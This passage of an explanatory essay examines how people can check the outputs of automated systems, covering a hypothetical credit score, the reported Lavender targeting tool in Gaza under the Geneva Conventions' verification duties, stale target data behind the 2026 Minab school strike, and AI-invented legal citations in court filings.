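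Suppose the agency's software also has a rule that nobody with an unpaid bill can score more than 55. The printed scorecard leaves this rule out, perhaps because it came from a simpler model built to imitate the software. Recalculating the applicant's score would not reveal the omission, because she scores 52 either way. But the explanation is false, because eight years at her address would raise her score only to 55, and the software would refuse her again.

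Comparison scores could expose the hidden rule if they included someone whose score it changes. One example is a person with one unpaid bill, 15 years at the same address, 20 years since opening a bank account and a home in the better type of district. The scorecard gives this person 95 points, while the software gives 55. A random sample could easily miss such people if they are rare, so the judge or an expert should select some unusual cases.

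The safest way to produce a counterfactual is to run the agency's software on an altered application. A judge could ask for the applicant's score without the bill, with the other type of district, and with eight years at her address, and compare the scores with the agency's explanation. This would reveal little of the formula, so the trade secret would be mostly safe. But the agency would need to have kept the version it used on the day of the refusal, and the judge would need a way to confirm that it was the same one.

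## Checking targets proposed by the Lavender scoring system

In war, the check has to come before the attack, because someone killed in an air strike cannot dispute a wrong score afterwards as a refused credit applicant can. The assessor is the officer who plans or approves the attack. Much of the recent debate about how such officers use software concerns Lavender, an Israeli military tool. According to press reports, it rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The Israeli military denies this.

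### What the law requires before an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets is probably also customary law, which binds even countries outside the treaty.

Under the rule of *distinction*, armed forces must always distinguish civilians from fighters and may attack only fighters and other military objectives. Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, as are people who take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the officer to treat them as one.

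Article 57(2)(a)(i) adds a duty to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective and has no special protection. Lawyers usually read "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that officers must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as lost time, extra staff, more danger to their own troops or missed targets. They may skip a check if its disadvantages are too great, but the attack must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality.

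*Proportionality* applies even when the target is certainly a fighter. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander judges this on the information available before the attack.

### Two accounts of Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and searched for those characteristics in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. People rated above a threshold became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at the peak.

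In earlier wars, intelligence staff had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander before the army could kill him at home. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that, according to the Guardian's sources, several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off. About two weeks into the new war, according to +972's sources, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the reasons for the selections or the raw intelligence.

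For supposed junior members, the only remaining identity check was an officer confirming that the target was male, often by listening to the target's voice, because the armed wings were thought to have no women. One officer, "B.", spent about 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human". A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target came home, and the air force bombed the house. The sources said the army later stopped mass-producing junior targets.

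The Israel Defense Forces describe the process very differently in IDF (2024), an online statement that they last updated in October 2026. They say that Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and that nobody may rely on it alone. They say an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

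The facts are still in dispute. The two accounts may differ partly because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did. But the accounts also conflict on whether Lavender rates people at all, and both can be right about that only if they describe different software.

Some evidence suggests that the military had tools like those the officers describe. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli commander explained how such a tool ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, though he stressed that humans make the decisions. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a November 2023 statement in which the IDF acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.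 This evidence does not show what an officer looked at before a particular strike.

Wolf uses the reported Lavender system as an example, without assuming that the report is accurate. The example works well because many experts expect armies to use tools of this kind.

### Where a wrong target can come from

Wolf divides the process that leads from the software to a strike into stages, because an error at any stage can lead an army to attack a civilian. He argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. Careful legal work on whether a factory is a military objective achieves little if the pilot then flies too high to tell it from similar civilian factories.

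| Stage | What the approving officer would have to see | What a rating of 87 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | The definition of the group, and why its members are lawful targets | Nothing |
| Choice of method | Error rates of the software and of the alternatives, measured in current conditions | Nothing |
| Choice of features and threshold | The signs the software looks for, how well they separate members from civilians, and the reason for the threshold | Nothing |
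| Classification | Evidence for and against this person's membership | Some resemblance to known members |
| Identification and location | What ties this person to this place, and when someone last confirmed it | Nothing |

**Legal qualification.** Wolf sees no sign that Lavender decided which groups the army could attack; people presumably did. But software can widen an approved group without anyone making a new legal decision. Hamas also ran a government in Gaza, and one of +972's sources said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative". A program that learns from such examples will look for more people like them, even if the lawyers approved attacks only on fighters.

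An army's analysts can classify people by hand or with the help of software. If classifying by hand is slower but puts fewer civilians on the target list, choosing it is a precaution, and the army has to weigh the lives saved against the targets missed. Wolf stresses that software is not necessarily less accurate.

**Choice of features and threshold.** Transporting ammunition for an armed group may itself make someone a lawful target, but most signs are more indirect. A book by an Israeli intelligence commander, quoted by +972, suggests looking for people who often change their phone or address, or who share a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Wolf calls these "proxy features" because they stand in for membership of the group. Each is weak evidence, but several together can be much stronger.

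War can weaken such signs further. Suppose that 60% of members and 10% of other residents change address often. The sign is six times as common among members, so it multiplies the odds of membership by six. If fighting drives people from their homes and the share among other residents rises to 50%, the same sign multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Software that still uses the old figure will overestimate the odds that many displaced civilians are members.

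A higher threshold puts fewer civilians on the list but misses more fighters. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of people who show every sign are members, but only half of all members show every sign, so an army that requires every sign will miss the other half. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. The invented figures below show how lowering the threshold can affect an accuracy rate of 90%.

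| | People listed | Members | Others | Share of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Added by lowering it to 80 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| New list | 15,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 20% |

An officer who applied the 90% figure from the original check to the new list would be badly wrong, and even more wrong about the people just added to it.

After the software selects someone, a person can look at some of the same data and judge whether the result seems right, which Wolf calls a plausibility test. They can also check something the software has not used. The reported voice check uses this second method, but it can catch a mistake only when the person selected is a woman. If 100 selections include ten civilians, two of them women, the check removes the two women and leaves eight civilians among the remaining 98. According to +972's sources, the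 people Lavender selected by mistake included police officers, militants' relatives, and people with the same name and nickname as a militant. Many of them would have passed the voice check as male.

The army may be right that a man is a member of an armed group and still bomb someone else. B. attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to targets who had given their phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Suppose that a list is right about membership 90% of the time, and that a phone leads to the listed man 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, only 81% of attacks will be aimed at a listed man who is in fact a member. Objects can also be misidentified, as when NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war after mistaking it for another building. Old target records can cause similar errors.

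The table's classification row gives the rating too much credit, because it isn't clear what a rating of 87 would mean. Wolf interprets the number at one point as the probability of membership and at another as a measure of how many of the signs a person shows. The commander spoke of ranking in the lecture, and a high rank would mean only that someone resembles known militants more than most residents do.

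Even an accurate probability would leave some doubt about this man, as the benefits score did about the applicant. The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is too much. But before concluding that the army has done everything feasible, an officer needs to know what remains uncertain and whether an hour's work could resolve it. The officer also needs to know who else is in the house to judge proportionality, and can't tell that from the rating.

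### A rating and a summary for the same man

Suppose an officer receives a rating of 87 for a man who may belong to a rocket unit. An analyst could give the officer a summary instead of the rating, like this invented example.

| Information | Source and date | Doubts and contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Talked about moving rockets | Intercepted call from his number, 3 March | His brother may have had the phone since February |
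| Belongs to the rocket unit | Informant, 20 February | The informant heard it from someone else |
| Is on a membership list | Captured document, two years old | Common name, no date of birth |
| Drives an ambulance | Hospital payroll, 1 March | Suggests that he is a civilian |
| Is at home now | Phone signal, ten minutes ago | Same phone as in the call |

Four of the five entries seem to support an attack, but the call and the location both come from the same phone. If the brother has it, the man may be neither the speaker nor the person in the house. The officer can ask someone to compare the voice with an older recording. The payroll entry raises a separate legal question, because medical staff have special protection.

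Software could use all five pieces of information and still produce only the number 87. If it treated the call and the location as independent evidence, the number would be too high, and the officer would have no way to notice.

A summary can also mislead, because an analyst who starts from a high rating may look mainly for evidence that confirms it, and the officer sees only what the analyst chose to include. Requiring analysts to list contrary evidence, or state where they looked for it without success, would help but wouldn't fully solve this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that both the analyst and the commander must understand how a model arrived at a target and its degree of certainty. It recommends corroboration from other sources, such as phone signals or informants, ideally even when the certainty is close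 to 100%.

The strongest practical objection to summaries is the time they take. Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but 74,000 hours at two hours each. The longer check would take 100 analysts 74 days, working ten hours a day. One of +972's sources defended the quick check, saying there is no time in war to investigate every junior militant.

This burden counts when deciding what is feasible, but so does the number of mistakes that a better check would prevent. Halving the error rate spares ten people in every 100 attacks if two in ten people on a list are civilians, but only one person in every 200 attacks if one in 100 are. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse when the army waits for a man to come home than when he is firing at its soldiers. Article 57 does not oblige an army to attack everyone on a list by a certain date.

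### One input among others

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says officers may use a tool's output but must consider it alongside all other information reasonably available, and describes someone who attacks solely because of the output as a "human rubber stamp".

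The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge an output. Users should see how the tool weights its data and how current the data are, but not in so much detail that they can't engage with it. Developers should document for users the limits of their tests, and retest the tool after any change that alters its effects. If the army did lower Lavender's threshold, that would seem to be such a change, and the original sample would no longer have been enough.

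The ICRC also thinks careful use of these tools can protect civilians. Software can combine more information than an analyst could read in time, warn troops that civilians are present, recognise protective emblems and help choose a weapon that does less damage. The IDF says its tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

B. defended the software differently, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because grief can distort an officer's judgement of a file. But according to +972, people in the same situation chose the threshold, and commanders shouted at them for more targets. The software applied their choices consistently, including any bad ones.

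Because the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, an output can more easily stop an attack than justify one. A warning that a man works for the civil defence may be enough to halt an attack until someone has looked into it. A high rating can be a good reason to start an investigation, but it is never enough by itself to justify an attack.

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) doubts that soldiers need explanations of AI as much as its designers do. Soldiers need to predict when a system will work, which Wood compares to working with animals in combat. An explanation might make soldiers trust the system too much. The argument is convincing for a missile that homes in on radar signals, because its users can learn when it is likely to fail.

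Wood's argument is less convincing for a list of people. Wood assumes that armies will set their systems to avoid false targets even if that means missing real ones, which is the opposite of what B. described. An officer may also be able to predict that one name in ten is wrong without knowing which one. To find out, the officer needs evidence about each man, and an explanation of the model is useful mainly if it leads to that evidence.

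### Can a number settle proportionality?

+972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. The IDF denies approving strikes by category and says it assesses the expected harm and military advantage of each strike. In a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, Steven Feldstein, who researches the use of AI in war, said the military appeared to have changed its threshold for acceptable civilian casualties.

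The US military and some of its allies have used similar limits, called *non-combatant casualty cut-off values*. If forecast civilian deaths are below the limit, a commander may be able to approve the strike without asking a superior. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that such figures turn a judgement about a particular situation into arithmetic, and that AI will extend this habit by producing more figures faster. Commanders may stay close to the first estimate they see even after new information arrives, which psychologists call *anchoring*. They may also lose the skill of judging for themselves.

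Writing the rule as a formula shows what the numbers leave out. Suppose an attack were lawful whenever

*C* ≤ *k* × *A*

where *C* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the expected military advantage and *k* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. *C* would have to combine deaths, injuries and damaged buildings. *A* has no natural unit. The Protocol gives no value for *k*, so whoever chooses one has made the legal judgement in advance, for situations that person has not seen. A fixed limit for all junior militants is cruder still, because it ignores differences in *A*. With a limit of 15, a strike that will probably kill 14 civilians passes whether the target guards an empty store or is about to launch a rocket.

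Defenders of cut-off values can reply that the values only determine who must approve a strike. A US general told a defence magazine, in an interview that +972 cites, that the cut-off for a strike on a low-level Islamic State commander was typically zero civilian deaths. The general needed special permission for a strike that might kill 15 civilians. A cut-off used this way adds a check, but it becomes dangerous when officers treat every strike below it as lawful, as +972's sources suggest Israeli officers did.

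Another reply is that judgement without numbers can be worse. Two commanders may reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, and a reviewer will find it hard to say which was unreasonable. The number of people in a house is also a question of fact, and leaving them uncounted does not make them safer. The ICRC accepts computerised casualty estimates as one source of information for the commander. Dorsey's case is therefore much stronger against letting an estimate settle the decision than against using it to inform the commander. Anchoring remains a risk in both cases, but an estimate such as "3 to 11 people, from phone data two days old" might reduce it by making the uncertainty obvious.

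Doubt about the target also affects proportionality, but an average can hide the effect. Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill the target and four civilians, and there is a 10% chance that the target is a civilian too. The expected number of civilian deaths rises only from 4 to 4.1, but one in ten such strikes kills five civilians and no lawful target.

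## Old target data and the Minab school strike

The Israeli officers said Lavender picked out new targets from surveillance data. On 28 February 2026, US forces appear to have bombed a building in Minab, in southern Iran, that had been in American files for years. The files still described it as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been, but it had become a primary school. Anyone checking the target needed to know how old that description was and what had changed since.

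### The strike and the unpublished report

The attack came on the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a Saturday, which is a school day there. AP (2026) reconstructed the events from video, satellite images and interviews. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to pick up their children. Some children were still waiting when missiles hit the school and the base next to it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which apparently only the United States uses in this war.

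On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly worked out the coordinates from the DIA's data. The military then opened a formal investigation, which Michigan Public (2026) expected to take months.

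An officer from outside Central Command submitted draft findings in April, and Central Command has kept them since. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that the investigation replaced this stage, but another source thought both could have been done at the same time. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Most of what outsiders know about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials and satellite images.

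The death toll is uncertain too. Airwars, a research group in London, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. AP says Iranian state media reported 168 dead, while Cohen says they reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations says at least 175 people died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Airwars's list of names is the most reliable of these counts because other people can check it, though it may leave out victims nobody could identify.

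### Ten years of visible changes

Satellite images showed the base building being turned into a school. The dates below come from AP, from an analysis of imagery in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and from 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report by China's Xinhua news agency on CNN's findings.

| Date | What the images showed, or who noticed |
|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base on the same site |
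| Mid-2015 to 2016 | Separate entrances, then a fence between school and base |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area, visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | A US analyst identifies the building as a school |
| 2022 | New walls around a nearby building, now a clinic |
| December 2025 | Many people apparently playing in the school yard |

The analyst's discovery never reached the people choosing targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst recorded it in a tool not linked to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

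The Decoder also relays a report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence and the entrances had been there for about three years. If the report is right, the label was older than the image, and someone could have seen that the label was wrong by looking closely at the image, but not from the image's date alone.

The military had warnings about its data. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites CNN's account, in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated alerts for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. According to Xinhua, both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. But Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, and analysts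 had time to update only the most threatening ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Some of the remaining entries relied on intelligence that was ten years old when the war began.

Reviewers could probably see that the data on Iran were generally old, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they could see what had changed at this building. A warning that covers many targets does not help an officer tell a working barracks from a former one that is now a school.

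### What Maven is known to display

The Pentagon's main software for planning strikes is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a "common operating picture" of the battlefield. He said it also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and drafts possible plans, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

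Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank ways to hit them. Maven also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program, and work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes.

These descriptions of what Maven does for a planner leave open whether a target on its screen comes with the date of the underlying evidence, the name of the last person who checked it, or a note from another system. The New Arab does not name the platform that contained the alerts, so it may or may not have been Maven.

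No published finding attributes the error to AI. Officials told The New York Times that it was probably human error, and Just Security reports that investigators are examining AI-assisted tools but that officials think it unlikely the tools played a role. Albergotti's sources expected that the base came from a target list the military had compiled over decades, and said that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and it is not public whether the base was among them. An officer reviewing the entry would have needed the same information whether or not AI had suggested the target.

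### Keeping the date of the evidence

Tracking provenance means attaching supporting evidence to each claim and keeping the date of that evidence whenever someone copies or edits the claim. Otherwise, old data can look new. Suppose a satellite photographs a building in 2013, an analyst labels it a barracks in 2014, a technician moves the entry to a new database in 2021, and a planner exports it in February 2026. A screen that displays "last updated 2021" is accurate, but the evidence is thirteen years old.

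The risk grows with age in a way that is easy to calculate. If a share *r* of the buildings on a list changes use each year, the share of labels that are wrong after *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

If 1% of correct labels became wrong each year (an invented rate), 10 of 1,000 would be wrong after one year, 49 after five and 96 after ten. An officer who can't see the date of the evidence can't tell which of these risks applies. Nobody seems to have published the real rate, but the military could estimate it by rechecking a random sample of old entries.

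The date also matters legally, because Additional Protocol I defines a military objective by the circumstances "ruling at the time". A building doesn't qualify just because it used to be part of a base. In cases of doubt, the Protocol also presumes that places normally used for civilian purposes, such as schools, are civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but Just Security treats the definition and the duty to verify as customary law, and US doctrine separately requires current target data.

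The United States accepts reasonable mistakes made in good faith, and whether a mistake is reasonable depends largely on what the officer could have found out. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the strike with a duty to do everything feasible, because the school was a fixed building and its conversion was visible in unclassified images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also describes a failure to take all feasible precautions. Military lawyers review targets at each level of command, but a lawyer who works from the same old label will not discover that it is wrong.

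### A minimum display for one target

Seven fields would probably be enough for a fixed target. The entries, based on the press reports, show what an officer might have seen for the Minab building.

| Field | Entry for the Minab building | What it tells the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact object | Database number and an outline of this one building | Whether the evidence concerns this building or the whole compound |
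| Claimed use, with date of evidence | Naval base, evidence from before the separation in 2013–2016 | Whether the evidence shows a military use now |
| Last check: who, when, using what | Several reviews, details not public | Whether anyone has tested the claim against newer evidence |
| Newest image beside the original | December 2025: fence, own entrance, people in the yard | Whether something visible has changed |
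| Conflicting information, and systems searched | Analyst's note, 2019: school | Whether there is doubt, and so a presumption of civilian use |
| No-strike list, with its date | Probably no entry, list out of date | How much the absence of an entry is worth |
| Open warnings, and who overrode them | "Update before use", overridden to save time | Whether a feasible check is still outstanding |

US target databases already identify each installation by a number, so the other fields could be added to that record. The outline is necessary because the law applies to each building separately, so a base can be a lawful target while a school inside the same outer wall is not.

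The field for the last check has to record what the reviewer looked at. If three people had compared the old label with the old picture, the note "reviewed three times" alone would have made the entry look more reliable than it was.

An empty field for conflicting information can mean that nobody has raised a doubt, or that the software never searched the system where somebody did. The Minab entry would have been empty for the second reason, because the analyst's tool was not connected to the database. The display should list the systems the software searched and those it could not reach. The officer still wouldn't have seen the analyst's note, but would have known that the search was incomplete.

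The pair of images is the most useful field because it works even when the databases are not connected. The military has software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources said reviewers look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and commonly request such a comparison if they notice an anomaly. But in a case like Minab, reviewers who had only outdated information would have seen little reason to request one. Software could instead run the comparison for every fixed target and list the buildings with visible changes first.

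Analysts may have had time to check every target. If a person needs 15 minutes to compare two images and look up the address online, 1,000 targets take 250 hours. That is one ten-hour day for 25 analysts, which fits within the usual review period. The 15 minutes are a guess, the analysts had other work, and some buildings change use without changing their appearance. But the school had brightly painted walls and a sports field, and it had been online for years. Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included it, as Reuters had found.

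Commanders reportedly set the alerts aside, and no display can prevent that. Recording who overrode a warning, and why, would at least make the choice deliberate. The record could also matter in a later prosecution. According to Just Security, a war crimes prosecution is unlikely because nobody appears to have known that the building was a school. It describes dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge, but only if investigators can tie the failure to a particular person. A log of overrides would help them do that, which may give officers a reason to resist keeping one.

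### Bad record-keeping or software that hides it?

The former officials whom Albergotti interviewed blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. They think software would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more images and public information than analysts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it in 2017.

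Staff cuts may have made this worse. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had slashed the center's staff, ending its work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places. People at the Pentagon already knew that the lists were out of date.

Just Security makes the main counterargument. If Maven or a similar tool took over the DIA's labels without verifying them, the mistake still began with people, but the software may have made an old label look like fresh analysis. A shared map might show a label from before 2016 and a radar signal from this morning as markers of the same size and colour. A planner might notice the old date if they had to request and read the file, but may never open it if they can drag the marker straight into a plan. Shanahan himself told Albergotti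 that people may rely too much on machine outputs and cut short "critical human review".

So far, the evidence for bad record-keeping is much stronger than the evidence against Maven. Several reports describe an old label, a note that was not passed on and ignored alerts, while the argument about Maven is still conditional. The same kind of mistake happened without such software in Belgrade, where an outdated map reportedly led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy. The haste CNN's sources described came from Pentagon leaders who wanted targets quickly.

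The error began with bad records, but it led to a strike only because reviewers also missed it. Software may have contributed by letting a limited number of people prepare more strikes than they could check. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. To find out whether software did contribute, investigators would have to establish whether the base passed through Maven, what the reviewer saw there, and how many other targets that person had to review the same day.

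There is also some reason to doubt the claim that AI would have caught the error. One of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool, possibly the one in which the analyst left the note, had detected the changes at the site. The finding never reached the database, so it made no difference. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. That seems worthwhile, provided the result appears on the screen of whoever approves the strike.

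### What Congress has done

Members of Congress have mainly tried to get information. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the Iran strikes. In June, senators tried to block his travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers called for its release again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Around that time, about two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong and what the Pentagon was doing to keep it from happening again. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told AP that he expected a full report.

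At a congressional hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This warning fits the Minab case, where people apparently approved the target at every stage. One more approval would have added little if the next person had seen the same label.

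The letters and the funding proposal would not change how officers verify a target. Officers would still start from the military's general doctrine, which applies whether or not AI was involved. Just Security reads the doctrine as requiring them to review all available intelligence and not simply accept an old label. But The Decoder describes *target vetting*, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, as optional. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it before the strike.

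Congress or the Pentagon could require vetting of any building in a populated area if the evidence for its military use is more than, say, a year old. This rule would have covered the Minab school. It would also have delayed some strikes on real bases, so it would need to allow exceptions for urgent threats and specify who may grant them.

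## Checking legal text written by language models

The target file in Minab described a building that had since changed. A language model can cite a made-up court decision in the same format as the real decisions around it.

Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder and two other crimes. In September 2025, a trial judge denied her a new trial in an order that a prosecutor had largely drafted. Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) found that nine of the order's citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point at issue. At the hearing in March 2026, the prosecutor said she did not believe her draft had contained them. Nine days later, she acknowledged using AI for the draft and her briefs without verifying the citations. She listed twelve more bad citations from the trial court and withdrew nine authorities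 from her latest brief.

The court suspended her from practising before it for six months. It also set the order aside and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side had drafted. Payne's appeal remained undecided. The judge may have been right to deny Payne a new trial, but no one could tell that from the order.

Two of the citations failed in different ways. *Bryant v. State* appears not to exist, although its citation gave a volume, page and year. *Hamm v. State* is a real 2014 decision, but it does not stand for what the prosecutor cited it for, so a clerk who checked only that it existed would have found nothing wrong. Even a real case that says what the brief claims may not support the conclusion, perhaps because a later court overturned it.

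*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists such mistakes with ways to catch them. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. The table regroups her list, with some additions, under the three questions a lawyer or judge has to answer.

| Question | What can go wrong | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
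| Does the source exist? | Invented case, or a real case's reference under another name | Looking up the citation |
| Does it say what the text claims? | Altered quotation, wrong page, ruling on a different point | Reading the passage |
| Does it support the conclusion? | Overturned decision, different facts, a stronger argument left out | A citator, and a lawyer who knows the case |

A *citator* is a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. The good ones require paid subscriptions, which people without a lawyer rarely have.

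Invented cases get most of the attention, but they are the easiest errors to prove in legal text written by language models. Hicks reports that in recent tests by the legal AI company Harvey, even the strongest models cited real cases but sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that it held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

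The database also includes decision-makers. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. Some entries name tools made for lawyers, such as CoCounsel and LexisNexis products. Other people may hardly notice that they are using AI. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that an English crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

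These figures count discovered errors, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI text, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Some of the growth may come from judges checking more.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often language models produce false legal citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a case with another name. The rate fell from around 25% for the early models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The test did not cover models released since, but its results show that newer versions do not always produce fewer false citations.

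A small error rate per citation adds up over a document. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate, and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures, but newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. These figures also leave out real cases cited for claims they don't support.

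Research tools that retrieve documents before answering still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates of 17% to 33% from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. Vendors may have changed their products since those tests, so the figures are better evidence that retrieval doesn't eliminate errors than of the current error rate.

### Linking a claim to the words of its source

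One remedy is to make the model attach an exact quotation and its location to every legal or factual claim. Software that uses no AI then searches the source for the quotation and rejects the claim if it finds no match. With a clean copy of the source, this check should catch every changed word. If the quotation matches, the reader can click on the claim to see the passage highlighted in context.

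A link is much less useful if no one has checked it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even systems with retrieval invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. It also describes a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, while 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

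Matched quotations settle the first question and part of the second. Suppose a model drafts a refusal of the invented benefit with the 1,500-euro income limit, counting the applicant's March bonus as income and quoting the regulation: "Income includes any payment from an employer." The quotation is exact and the link works, but the next subsection excludes one-off payments. An official will probably notice this if the whole section is visible, but can't if only the highlighted sentence is.

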